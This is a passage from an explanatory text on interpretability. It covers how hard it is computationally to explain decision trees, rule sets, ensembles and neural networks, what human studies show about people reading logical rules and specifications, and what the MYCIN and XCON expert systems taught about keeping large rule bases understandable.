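We can shorten a path fairly quickly by trying to drop each input in turn. To check whether the remaining inputs suffice, we follow every branch they allow and see whether every leaf we reach gives the same output. In the four-variable example, this removes x1 and x2, after which neither x3 nor x4 can be dropped.

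This method always finds a reason that we can't shorten further, but a smaller one may exist. For "x1 or (x2 and x3)" with all three inputs at 1, dropping x1 first leaves {x2, x3}, although x1 alone would have been enough. Finding the smallest reason is much harder, even for a decision tree.

### How hard is each question?

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time to solve them grows with the size of the input, which here includes the model. Five classes matter for these results:

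- **P** contains the yes/no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube.
- **NP** contains the problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. If someone proposes flipping three inputs of a network, we can check the proposal by running the network again, even if finding it took a long search.
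- **coNP** contains the problems where every "no" has such a proof. One counterexample shows that a set of inputs is not a sufficient reason.
- **The second level of the polynomial hierarchy**, specifically the class written Σ₂ᵖ, contains problems where someone can propose an answer but checking it is itself a coNP problem. To show that a network's decision has a sufficient reason of five inputs, we would have to propose five and then show that no setting of the others changes the output.
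- **#P** contains problems of counting solutions, which can be harder than finding one.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to that class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. The comparisons below depend on this and similar assumptions.

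These are the results of Barceló and colleagues:

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Decision diagrams are in an easier complexity class than multilayer networks for all four queries, which supports the usual view. Diagrams are easy to analyse because a program can work upwards from the leaves. To find the minimum number of changes to the input that would give the opposite output, it assigns zero to each leaf with that output and rules out the other leaves. At each question, it takes the smaller of the number for the branch that the input follows and one plus the number for the other branch. The number at the top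 is the answer. Counting works in much the same way.

Perceptrons allow a different shortcut, because each input contributes separately to the sum. The lender's policy from the first chapter fits in one perceptron, which grants the loan if 2 × income + record + guarantor is at least 3. An applicant with a steady income, a blemished record and a guarantor scores exactly 3. We find the smallest sufficient reason by fixing the most helpful facts first. Fixing only the income guarantees a score of 2, which isn't enough. Adding the guarantor guarantees 3, so those two facts are the smallest sufficient reason. In a tree, the importance of one answer can depend on the others, so we can't rank them like this.

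Even in this table, the logical model is not always the easier one. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is in an easier class for a perceptron, which is a very simple neural network, than for a decision tree, while counting completions is easier for the tree. A computer can still approximate the count for a perceptron quickly, and Barceló and colleagues show that this is not possible for multilayer networks under standard assumptions.

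### Rule sets can be as hard as networks

The logical models in the table are all trees or diagrams. The lender's policy in its original form is a set of rules, and rule sets behave differently. "(Income and record) or (income and guarantor)" is in disjunctive normal form, meaning it joins several "and" conditions with "or".

Suppose we ask whether the empty set is a sufficient reason for such a model's output. We are asking whether the output is the same for everyone, whatever their inputs. For a tree, we only have to check that all the leaves agree. For a rule set that grants a loan whenever some rule applies, we have to find out whether the formula is always true. Here is a small example:

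1. If x1 is true, output 1.
2. If x1 is false and x2 is true, output 1.
3. If x2 is false, output 1.

These rules cover every case, but we have to combine them to see that. Checking this may be impractical for thousands of rules over hundreds of inputs. The check is coNP-complete even when no rule has more than three conditions, so checking a sufficient reason is in the same complexity class for rule sets as for multilayer networks.

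Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) used this connection in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* to study models that people usually consider transparent. They covered decision sets, which are unordered rules like the lender's, and decision lists, where the first rule that applies determines the output. They found both considerably harder to explain than decision trees.

One difference between logical models is how hard it is to find the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse a decision. An applicant with all three favourable facts satisfies both of the lender's rules, so reversing the decision means breaking both. Losing the income breaks both. When many rules overlap, we have to find the fewest inputs whose change would break every rule that applies. This is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. In a decision tree, we can find the smallest change in polynomial time.

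The other two queries are also hard for rule sets. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) confirmed that finding the smallest sufficient reason for a formula in disjunctive normal form is as hard as it is for a multilayer network. Counting the cases that satisfy such a formula is a standard #P-complete problem, but there are fast methods for approximating that count, which gives rule sets one advantage.

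The important difference seems to be overlap. Every input to a tree reaches exactly one leaf, but several rules can apply to the same input. If we replace rule 3 above with "if x1 and x2 are both false, output 1", the rules no longer overlap, and we can add up the cases they cover. They cover two, one and one, which makes all four. With the original rule 3, we would count one case twice and get five. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, point out that decision trees are a special case of formulas whose conditions don't overlap, and that these formulas keep the useful structure of trees.

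Rules and networks end up in the same complexity classes partly because some of the proofs about networks are really about logic. Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can quickly turn any logical circuit into an equivalent network. An "and" of three inputs, for example, becomes a neuron that adds them up, subtracts 2 and outputs 0 if the result is negative. Networks can therefore represent any logical formula, however difficult. This is part of why they are hard to explain in the worst case, and an equally unrestricted logical language will be just as hard to explain.

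Despite these results, the lender's two rules are still easy to explain. Ordyniak and colleagues also give a method for decision lists. Its running time is proportional to a^k times the square of the list's size, where a is the number of conditions in the longest rule and k is the largest number of changes considered. With three conditions per rule and up to four changes, a^k is only 81. They found that all the explanation problems they studied become manageable when there are few enough rules. The problems become hard when a model has many rules that interact.

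### Many small models together

Companies that use decision trees often use many together. A random forest takes a majority vote among its trees, and boosted trees combine weighted votes. Bassan and colleagues found that all four queries are in the same complexity classes for these ensembles as for multilayer networks. This is true even if every tree is tiny, so making each tree more readable doesn't solve the problem.

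Reducing the number of trees does help, because a computer can then check every combination of leaves. Three trees of 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations, while 100 such trees have up to 10^200. For any fixed number of trees, three of the queries take polynomial time. The exception is the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-complete even for one tree. The researchers suggest using a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones when explanations matter, but their advice is about computing time, and a person might prefer to read the shallow ones.

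Linear models lose their advantage much sooner, because combining just two can make it hard to find the minimum change or check a sufficient reason. Suppose one perceptron outputs yes if a weighted sum is at least 5,000, and the other outputs yes if the same sum is at most 5,000. Both output yes only when the sum is exactly 5,000. Finding inputs that produce an exact total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

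### One decision or all of them?

All these queries concern a single decision. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, asked what happens when an explanation has to cover every decision the model could make. A global sufficient reason is a set of inputs that always fixes the output, whatever values those inputs take. For the smallest sufficient reason, the ranking of trees and perceptrons reverses:

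| Smallest sufficient reason for | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Every decision | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

The global problem is easier for trees because it has only one irreducible answer, the set of inputs that can ever change the tree's output. We can drop the other inputs in any order and always end up with this set.

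For a perceptron, it can be difficult to tell whether an input ever makes a difference. Suppose one input has a weight of 1 and the others have weights of 6, 10 and 15. If the threshold is 17, the small input matters, because 6 and 10 add up to 16 and it can bring the total to 17. If the threshold is 20, it never matters, because no combination of the other weights adds up to 19. With many large weights, this becomes the subset-sum problem again.

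A practical drawback of global sufficient reasons is that they often include nearly every input. For the lender's policy, the reason must include all three facts because each changes the decision for some applicant. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues therefore study a weaker requirement, where the chosen inputs only have to preserve the output with at least a given probability.

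For one decision, this weaker requirement can make the search harder. In the earlier example, (x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4), suppose we want at least a 60% chance of getting 1 and set each unfixed input by tossing a fair coin. Fixing x3 = 1 gives 62.5%. If we also fix x2 at its actual value of 0, the chance falls to 50%. Since adding a true fact can make an explanation worse, we may be able to drop several inputs together even when we can't drop any one of them alone, so dropping inputs one at a time is no longer reliable. Finding an irreducible explanation of this kind is NP-hard (at least as hard as anything in NP) even for a decision tree.

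The difficulty disappears when we average over all decisions. If we draw two inputs at random, the formula gives them the same output about 51% of the time. If we require both inputs to have the same value of x2, this rises to about 58%. Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing another variable never makes an explanation worse on this average measure. We can therefore find an irreducible global explanation in polynomial time for any model that runs quickly, including a neural network, if we take the averages over a fixed dataset.

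So a global question about a neural network can be computationally easier to answer than a local question about a tree. The two are not quite comparable, because the network's explanation covers only the examples in the dataset. Still, the result shows that the difficulty can depend more on the question than on the model.

Some neural networks are also easier to explain than others. SHAP is a popular method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Computing its values exactly takes polynomial time for decision trees but is intractable for neural networks in general. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) studies networks whose weights and neuron outputs are all +1 or −1, and shows that the computation takes polynomial time if the number of neurons in each layer is limited. Limiting the number of layers instead doesn't help. These restrictions are severe,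 but they make some neural networks tractable to explain, much as banning overlap does for rules.

### The size of the model

These classes measure time relative to the size of the model, but the model itself can be very large. For example, the parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. With 20 inputs, a decision tree for this function must test every input on every path, because flipping an untested input would change the correct answer but not the leaf. The tree therefore needs 2^20, or 1,048,576, leaves. A flat list of rules for the odd cases still needs 524,288 rules, because each rule must mention all 20 inputs.

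A neural network can compute the same function with 21 of the simple threshold neurons from the first chapter. The first of 20 hidden neurons outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output neuron adds the first result, subtracts the second, keeps alternating, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds 0.5. The total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 when three inputs are 1, and 0 when four are. A polynomial-time method for explaining trees helps little if the tree is tens of thousands of times larger than the network.

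But parity doesn't show that logic needs more space than a network. A decision diagram needs 39 questions, because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. A logic program can do something similar by defining an intermediate symbol for "the count so far is odd" and updating it 19 times. Trees and flat rules are large here because they can't store and reuse intermediate results.

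However, the same hardness results apply to compact logical models such as circuits with intermediate symbols, because these circuits can express anything a network of this kind can. We also cannot expect a program that quickly turns every network into an equivalent decision diagram. If one existed, we could translate a network and then find its minimum change in polynomial time, which would prove that P equals NP.

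### Looking for circuits inside a network

The queries so far are about inputs and outputs. Researchers who study the inside of trained networks also look for circuits, which are small parts that do a particular job on their own. A natural goal is to find the smallest part that gives the same outputs as the whole network.

Even checking a proposed circuit can be hard. Suppose we delete all hidden neurons and keep only an output neuron that always gives 1. This circuit matches the original network only if the original also outputs 1 for every input. Since a network can encode any logical formula, checking this is as hard as checking that a formula is always true. Finding the smallest circuit adds a search over all possible parts.

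Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analyse this search in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). In their unified study, Bassan and colleagues cite this paper among the evidence that explanations with guarantees are often hard to compute, and typically harder for more complex models.

Testing a circuit on only a sample of inputs is quick, but the circuit may behave differently on an input outside the sample. Engineers face a similar trade-off when they try to prove properties of networks, which a later chapter covers.

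### Worst cases, typical models and people

A hardness result means that no fast method works for every model in a class, assuming the usual beliefs about P and NP are correct, but a particular model in that class may still be easy. The parity network belongs to a hard class, yet we can answer all four queries about it immediately. Flipping any input changes the output, the only sufficient reason is all 20 inputs, and if we leave any input free, exactly half of the cases give 1.

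The results also have little bearing on small models, where a computer can try every combination of inputs. For larger tree ensembles, researchers already compute explanations with solvers designed for NP-complete problems, which often work well in practice. The theorems don't show whether networks from ordinary training resemble the hard cases in the proofs. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work, and Ordyniak and colleagues warn against drawing immediate practical conclusions from theirs.

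A more basic limitation for anyone who wants to understand a mechanism is that the answers to all four queries depend only on which inputs lead to which outputs. The answers are therefore the same for the first chapter's two loan networks, even though their internal steps differ.

Renaming the inputs changes neither the answers nor the computing time. A reason made up of 400 pixel values could be quick to compute but useless to a reader. Barceló and colleagues accept that most definitions of interpretability involve human judgment, and they don't claim that their own is the right one. A person might well prefer 20 overlapping rules to a tree with thousands of leaves, even though a computer can analyse the tree more efficiently.

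## Do people understand rules and formulas when tested?

The theorems in the previous chapter are about computing time. To learn what people can do with a logical model, researchers have to show them one and ask questions with right and wrong answers. The results depend a lot on which questions they ask.

### Checking a robot's rules

Some robotics researchers write or learn a robot's behaviour as logical formulas, partly because they expect people to be able to check the formulas. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this expectation with signal temporal logic, a language for describing how measurements change over time. Its formulas use operators such as "always" and "eventually", each with a time interval attached.

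The researchers quote a fairly simple formula from earlier work. The original is a line of symbols, but in words it comes to this:

- If z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, then v must be at least 3.31 throughout the period from 473 to 490.
- Otherwise, y must be below 10.54 at least once between times 473 and 491.

Even in English, a reader has to know what z, v and y measure before they can picture the behaviour that the formula allows.

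In the experiment, 62 adults judged specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins by reaching a flag and bringing it home while avoiding any red agents, which never move. Most participants were volunteers from the general public, but the researchers also recruited specialists in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each person saw 30 pairs of a starting position and a specification. For each pair, they decided whether the specification was valid, was impossible for any plan to satisfy, or allowed plans that lose. A specification was valid only if every plan that satisfied it would win.

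It's easy to misjudge whether a specification is valid. Suppose that the blue agent starts at home, and the specification requires it to be at the flag at least once and at home at least once in the first 30 steps, and never to touch a red agent. This specification is invalid because the agent can satisfy it by walking to the flag and staying there, which loses the game. We can miss this because we naturally imagine the agent fetching the flag and returning.

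Participants got 13.6 out of 30 right on average, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing among the three answers at random would give about 33%. However, half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would average 50%.

People judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but they were wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This is worrying for anyone who relies on people to catch dangerous rules, a problem that a later chapter discusses.

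### Did training or plain English help?

The researchers showed each specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. People tended to prefer the English, while some found the tree the easiest format and others the hardest. But the format made no significant difference to accuracy. The English version had no unfamiliar symbols, so such symbols can't be the whole explanation. The length and nesting of the specifications had no significant effect either, although all of them were quite short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

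People who were more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 people who rated their familiarity at 4 or 5 out of 5 were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The other participants were slightly more confident in their correct answers, but the difference was too small to be useful. Specialists rarely check specifications by hand in their own work, so their training may not have prepared them for this task.

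Siu and colleagues also looked at how often other researchers had tested the claim. They searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that connected temporal logic with interpretability, explainability or transparency, and found 25 that presented formal specifications as readable by people. Three cited relevant social science research. No paper had anyone other than its own authors interpret the specifications it produced.

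Siu and colleagues summarise some earlier experiments on trained readers. Vinter and colleagues studied computer scientists who knew Z, a formal language for specifying software. These readers sometimes interpreted specifications as they would everyday language, especially when a specification mentioned things in the real world. McDermott complained that suggestive names can hide what a symbol tracks, but a familiar word may also lead a reader to reason incorrectly. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

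Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer tested students in a specification course, who interpreted the symbols of the specification language Z correctly 89% of the time but did worse on logical implications (79%) and incomplete operations (63%). Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula in linear temporal logic, a related language. Greenman's participants did better than those in the capture-the-flag experiment, but the scores aren't directly comparable because Greenman's participants had some training and only two possible answers. Their question was also easier, since checking one sequence against a formula takes much less work than deciding whether every sequence that satisfies the formula is acceptable.

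### Trying out plans before answering

Perhaps people would do better if they had to work through examples. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 55 adults and a similar game, in which the blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to the red players. This time the only possible answers were valid and invalid, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

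One group gave their answers without drawing plans. The other two had to draw three plans that satisfied the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, the software also checked whether each plan satisfied the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
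| Draw plans, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw plans, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, although drawing plans roughly doubled the time people spent. These figures leave out people who gave up. Overall accuracy was 65%, which is better than guessing but too low for most practical uses. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also lasted a single session, and Hurley and colleagues note that much of the strong evidence for this kind of teaching comes from courses that ran for a semester or more.

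In the group without feedback, 34% of the plans people drew broke the specification, so many people had misread at least part of it. Correct answers were more likely than wrong ones to come with plans that satisfied the specification when it was valid, but less likely when it was invalid. The reversal probably occurred because people who wrongly answered "valid" understood the constraints well enough to draw three legal winning plans, but overlooked a legal plan that lost.

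One participant described a better approach, imagining that the robot wanted to be caught and then checking whether the specification would prevent it. The researchers suggest testing people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers, and having software generate unusual plans for people to examine.

### Applying learned rules to new cases

The favourable evidence comes mostly from experiments where people use rules to classify individual cases. It goes back to the AI researcher Donald Michie, who in 1988 proposed three standards for machine learning. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) restates them:

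- **Weak** machine learning improves its predictions by learning from data.
- **Strong** machine learning also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols.
- **Ultra-strong** machine learning also teaches the result to people, who then perform better than they would by studying the data alone.

An ordinary neural network meets the weak standard, and a program that learns readable rules meets the strong one. But only an experiment with people can show that a system meets the ultra-strong standard. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Muggleton and colleagues were the first to show that a system met it, in 2018.

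To measure comprehensibility, they adapted the reading comprehension tests that schools give to children. They defined a program's comprehensibility, for a particular group of people, as the average accuracy with which those people can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. This is close to Lipton's simulatability, but it depends on the readers, so the same program can be comprehensible to programmers and incomprehensible to everyone else.

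The main experiment used 43 cognitive science students who knew some logic and Prolog, a programming language made of logical rules. The hidden concept had the same structure as "grandparent", which we can define with four rules:

1. A is a grandparent of C if A is the mother of B and B is the mother of C.
2. A is a grandparent of C if A is the mother of B and B is the father of C.
3. A is a grandparent of C if A is the father of B and B is the mother of C.
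4. A is a grandparent of C if A is the father of B and B is the father of C.

The researchers disguised this as an invented chemistry problem. A program called Metagol learned the four rules by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit the positive examples but not the negative ones.

One group of 22 students first tried to work out the concept from the same examples. Only one stated it correctly, and the researchers left that student out of the comparison. The remaining 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test of new questions. After seeing Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on a second test. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because a separate group of 21 students, who saw the rules before taking any test on this concept, averaged 4.33.

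This is good evidence that people can apply a short set of logical rules that they couldn't have found themselves. The size of the benefit is less certain. Five of the seven questions asked only whether a relation held between two things, so guessing on those would have given about 2.5 correct answers. The students who scored 1.76 probably declined to answer many of the questions, and the gap might have been smaller if they had been required to guess. The experiment also compared rules only with bare examples, so it doesn't show whether another kind of explanation would have worked as well.

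### Do names matter to readers?

In an earlier experiment for the same 2018 paper, the researchers gave 78 students programs for four family relations, such as "grandfather" and "ancestor". Each program called the relation it defined "p". Some students saw the words "mother" and "father" in the rules, while others saw q1 and q2, much like the renaming test in the second chapter. The researchers asked the students what "p" meant and tested them on new cases.

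Students who could give the relation its proper name answered significantly more of the questions correctly. In a pilot study with 16 computing students, some worked out a name before answering without being asked to. So people may use names to reason, by replacing a list of conditions with a concept they already know. However, the link between naming and correct answers is only a correlation, and stronger students may have been better at both.

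The researchers also tested whether an intermediate term helps. Defining "great-grandparent" with only mothers and fathers takes eight rules, one for each combination of three links. Defining "parent" first reduces this to three rules. The evidence that the shorter version was easier to understand was weak. Only students who saw the meaningless names and answered the questions before naming the relation seemed to benefit, and that result was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09).

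### When explanations make people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tested whether learned rules could also teach people a strategy. They began with noughts and crosses but found no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played it well. They then disguised it as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The possible moves and winning combinations exactly match those of noughts and crosses, but the layout hides this.

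A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules use pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line with the third space empty. To win in two moves, for example, a player makes a move that gives them two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player completes the other.

Participants took a test, trained on nine positions and then took a second test. During training, everyone learned which moves were correct, and half also saw explanations in words and pictures that the researchers had prepared from the learned rules. The main comparison covered 58 people, 29 in each group, who were recruited online and whose scores on the first test were near the average.

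The effect depended on the length of the strategy:

- **One move:** the explanations made no significant difference. Spotting an immediate win is easy, and applying the rule takes as much effort as looking for the win directly.
- **Two moves:** people who saw explanations did significantly better than those who learned alone.
- **Three moves:** people who saw explanations did worse afterwards than before.

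The rule for three moves is much harder to hold in mind. The player first makes a move that creates exactly one pair, which the opponent has to block. The player then needs a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. The full rule has seven parts. When participants described their strategies, those recruited online could rarely describe more than two of the parts, and a group of university students rarely more than four. Nobody described the whole strategy well.

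Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" to explain these results. A rule helps only if it is simple enough for people to learn and takes less mental effort to apply than solving the problem without it. This seems plausible, and it explains why a perfectly accurate explanation can be useless or even harmful. But the researchers used the same experiment both to estimate how much people could learn and to support the theory. The student comparison included only nine people, far too few to help. The limits of two and four parts may not apply to other tasks.

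If long rules overwhelm people, teaching the rules in stages may help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tried this with merge sort, which sorts items by repeatedly combining shorter ordered lists. Their participants had no programming background. People who learned to merge two ordered lists before learning to sort did better than people who learned in the opposite order, and some rediscovered the strategy of dividing the problem into smaller ones. Explanations from learned rules also helped people adopt more efficient methods. So how much a person can understand depends on what they already know as well as on the size of the final program.

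### Explanations written by language models

In the earlier experiments, experts had to turn the learned rules into useful explanations by hand. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this. Their participants learned how to find a faulty component in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The researchers then checked whether people could apply the same strategy to a blocked water system and to searching for a number in an ordered list.

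The best tests divide the remaining possibilities evenly. If any of eight components might be faulty, a test that separates them into two groups of four gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one component from the other seven gives only about 0.54 bits on average. The researchers scored each choice by comparing the information it would provide with that from the best available test.

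Of the 144 people whose results were analysed, 40 learned without explanations, 62 saw explanations written by language models, and 42 saw short ones written by experts. The groups did not differ significantly in any of the three settings. In a further analysis of the 56 people who did well on their first question, those who saw the experts' explanations made considerably better choices in the circuit task than those who saw the language models' explanations or none. But this analysis was exploratory, and dividing people into enough subgroups will sometimes produce a difference by chance.

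The language models' explanations were longer and more detailed than the handmade ones from the earlier experiments on games and sorting, and other language models had rated them higher, but those ratings did not predict what people learned. The explanations came from models available in early 2025. Newer models may write better ones, but researchers would need another experiment with people to find out.

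### Rules, trees, tables and weighted sums

Other experiments compare ways of presenting the same kind of model. In 2011, Huysmans and colleagues tested several classification formats, including decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with the resulting decision. People using the tables were more accurate, faster and more confident than people using the other formats, and most preferred the tables. The same year, Allahyari and Lavesson found that people rated decision trees as more understandable than rules. Their study relied on opinions, so it is weaker evidence about what people could do with either model.

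Lakkaraju and colleagues compared decision lists with decision sets in 2016. To understand the tenth rule in a list, a reader has to remember that the first nine did not apply, but a reader can consider each rule in a set separately. People using decision sets answered questions faster and more accurately than people using decision lists, and were three times as accurate when describing a class in their own words. The complexity results in the previous chapter give no reason to expect such a large difference, since both kinds of model are considerably harder for a computer to explain than a decision tree.

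So format can matter, although it made no significant difference in the capture-the-flag experiment. One possible reason is that a good layout helps people find the rule that applies to a case but doesn't help them imagine all the plans a specification allows.

A rule can also be convincing for bad reasons. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim link how plausible people find rules to known biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, where people judge "A and B" more likely than A alone. A reader with this bias might trust a rule more because it has an extra condition, even though the condition only reduces the number of cases the rule covers.

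People can also follow a weighted sum without being good at judging it. In experiments published in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed 3,800 participants a linear model's estimates of apartment prices in New York. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers either displayed its weights or hid them. When the model used two facts, people who saw the weights were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing the weights made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. They might have found the mistakes more easily if they had focused on the apartment rather than the calculation.

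### Which tasks did people do well?

People did best when they had to follow a few rules for one case at a time, for example to predict a small model's output for a given input without planning several steps ahead. The students who learned the disguised grandparent rules could do this after studying them only briefly. These results support the claim that logic is readable, at least for readers with some training in logic.

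They did much worse when they had to judge whether a set of rules was safe, which requires considering every behaviour the rules allow. As with checking a sufficient reason in the previous chapter, a single counterexample is enough to disprove the claim, but people seem to give too much weight to the successful examples. Faults were also difficult to find because they were usually plans that people hadn't thought of. Being able to follow a rule is therefore poor evidence that someone can check it.

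None of these experiments asked the same questions of people given a set of rules and people given a neural network with tools for inspecting it, so they can't show which kind of system people understand better. People who averaged 45% with formulas might have done even worse with a network's weights, and they probably couldn't have checked a large network by reading it. A fair comparison would also need two equally capable systems, for the reasons in the second chapter.

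## Do logic-based systems stay readable as they grow?

The rule sets in those experiments were small enough to fit on a page. Companies and hospitals have run systems with hundreds or thousands of rules, and the people who built and repaired them left fairly detailed accounts of what they could and couldn't understand.

### How MYCIN answered questions

In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program with several hundred rules for identifying the bacteria behind serious infections and recommending antibiotics. It never entered routine hospital use, but its explanations influenced many later systems. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It searched for rules that could settle the goal, then turned each condition in those rules into a further goal, and prompted the doctor for facts along the way.

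The doctor could also question the program. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN displayed a question about whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category, and printed the rule it was trying to use. The organism already met three of the rule's conditions, which concerned its reaction to a standard stain, its rod shape and its ability to live with or without oxygen. If the patient had also caught the infection outside hospital, there would be strong evidence (0.8, where 1 means certainty) that the organism belonged to a particular family of gut bacteria.

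If the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up a level and showed the rule that used the category to find the organism's identity. Typing HOW moved down, to how MYCIN had established a particular point. For the point about oxygen, it cited another rule. For the stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the earlier question.

MYCIN could do this because it kept a record of every goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and the condition that had made each failed rule fail. WHY and HOW let users move around this record. The researchers had also built all the rules from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could translate a new rule into English without anyone writing an explanation for it.

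These explanations were faithful in the sense of the first chapter, because they showed the doctor the rules the program had used. Researchers still have to guess at the mechanism of most neural networks.

### What the rules left out

Clancey then tried to use the same rules to teach medical students, through a tutoring program called GUIDON. He expected this to be fairly simple and was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, he traces the problem to knowledge that the rule writers had used but never written down.

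Clancey's best-known example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. A student who asked about this rule could learn where MYCIN used it, but not why it was right. The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. Only a doctor who knows this can see that the rule prevents a cosmetic harm and might be worth breaking to save a child's life. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he wrote an essay in 1975 asking why the rule was so difficult to understand.

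The rules also obscured MYCIN's strategy. One of them began "if age is greater than 17 and the patient is an alcoholic". The age condition was there to stop the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but it looks like a medical fact about the disease. The order of the conditions determined which questions came first, and the people who wrote the rules didn't record why they chose that order. MYCIN tried the rules themselves in the order people had typed them in, which had no medical basis.

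Clancey found that the numbers in MYCIN's rules generally mixed probability with a judgment about how important it was to consider the diagnosis when choosing treatment. A student might misread 0.8 as simply the strength of the link between a symptom and a cause. A 0.4 in a MYCIN rule may therefore lack the definite meaning it had in the second chapter's rain example. This is a failure by Lipton's standard of decomposability, even though people regarded MYCIN as a model of transparency.

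Adding the missing reasons doesn't obviously fix this, because each reason has further reasons behind it. Explaining the tetracycline rule, for example, soon requires the chemistry of bone. Physicians also often couldn't justify rules that they believed and followed. Clancey did write a program that explained 40 rules about bacterial meningitis by connecting them to the stages of an infection, such as how an organism enters the body. The program could do this because he had identified those stages himself and supplied them. In his 1993 retrospective, Clancey called such justifications design rationales, written afterwards, which help people interpret and improve a rule. He no longer regarded them as objective proof that the rule is correct.

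MYCIN's explanations accurately described its steps but didn't give readers the reasons for them. The system was of moderate size, and the people who wrote it were available to answer questions.

### XCON and the cost of changing rules

XCON, first called R1, was much larger and had commercial value. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers that customers could configure from thousands of parts, so an order might omit a cable or include boards that didn't fit. XCON checked each order, added any missing parts and drew up a layout.

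*Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) gives a favourable account of XCON, a system for configuring computer orders. Three earlier attempts to automate the task in conventional code had failed, partly because developers found it hard to understand how the pieces interacted or to add new knowledge. XCON put the knowledge into explicit rules, and by 1986 it was configuring over 97% of orders for the main line of machines. This is reasonable evidence that notation can help, although the comparison is with ordinary programs, not neural networks.

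The early 1980 prototype had about 750 rules, and over 50 person-years of work brought the total to about 3,500. Less than 40% of the added rules made major refinements to the existing knowledge. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and another 15% extended the task to things like laying out cables. Bobrow and colleagues concede that maintenance was expensive, even though the rule format was supposed to make such changes easy to manage.

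A year later, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, put XCON's size at 6,200 rules. The gap between the two totals is too large for one year of ordinary growth, so they may reflect different dates or ways of counting. About half of the rules changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change.

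A person could read any one of those rules, but it was hard to know what else would happen after changing one. XCON's rules responded to a shared record of the job's current state, and one rule could alter that record in a way that triggered others. A system with 750 rules has about 281,000 pairs that might interact, and one with 6,200 rules has about 19 million. Most pairs don't interact, but the rules themselves don't show which ones do.

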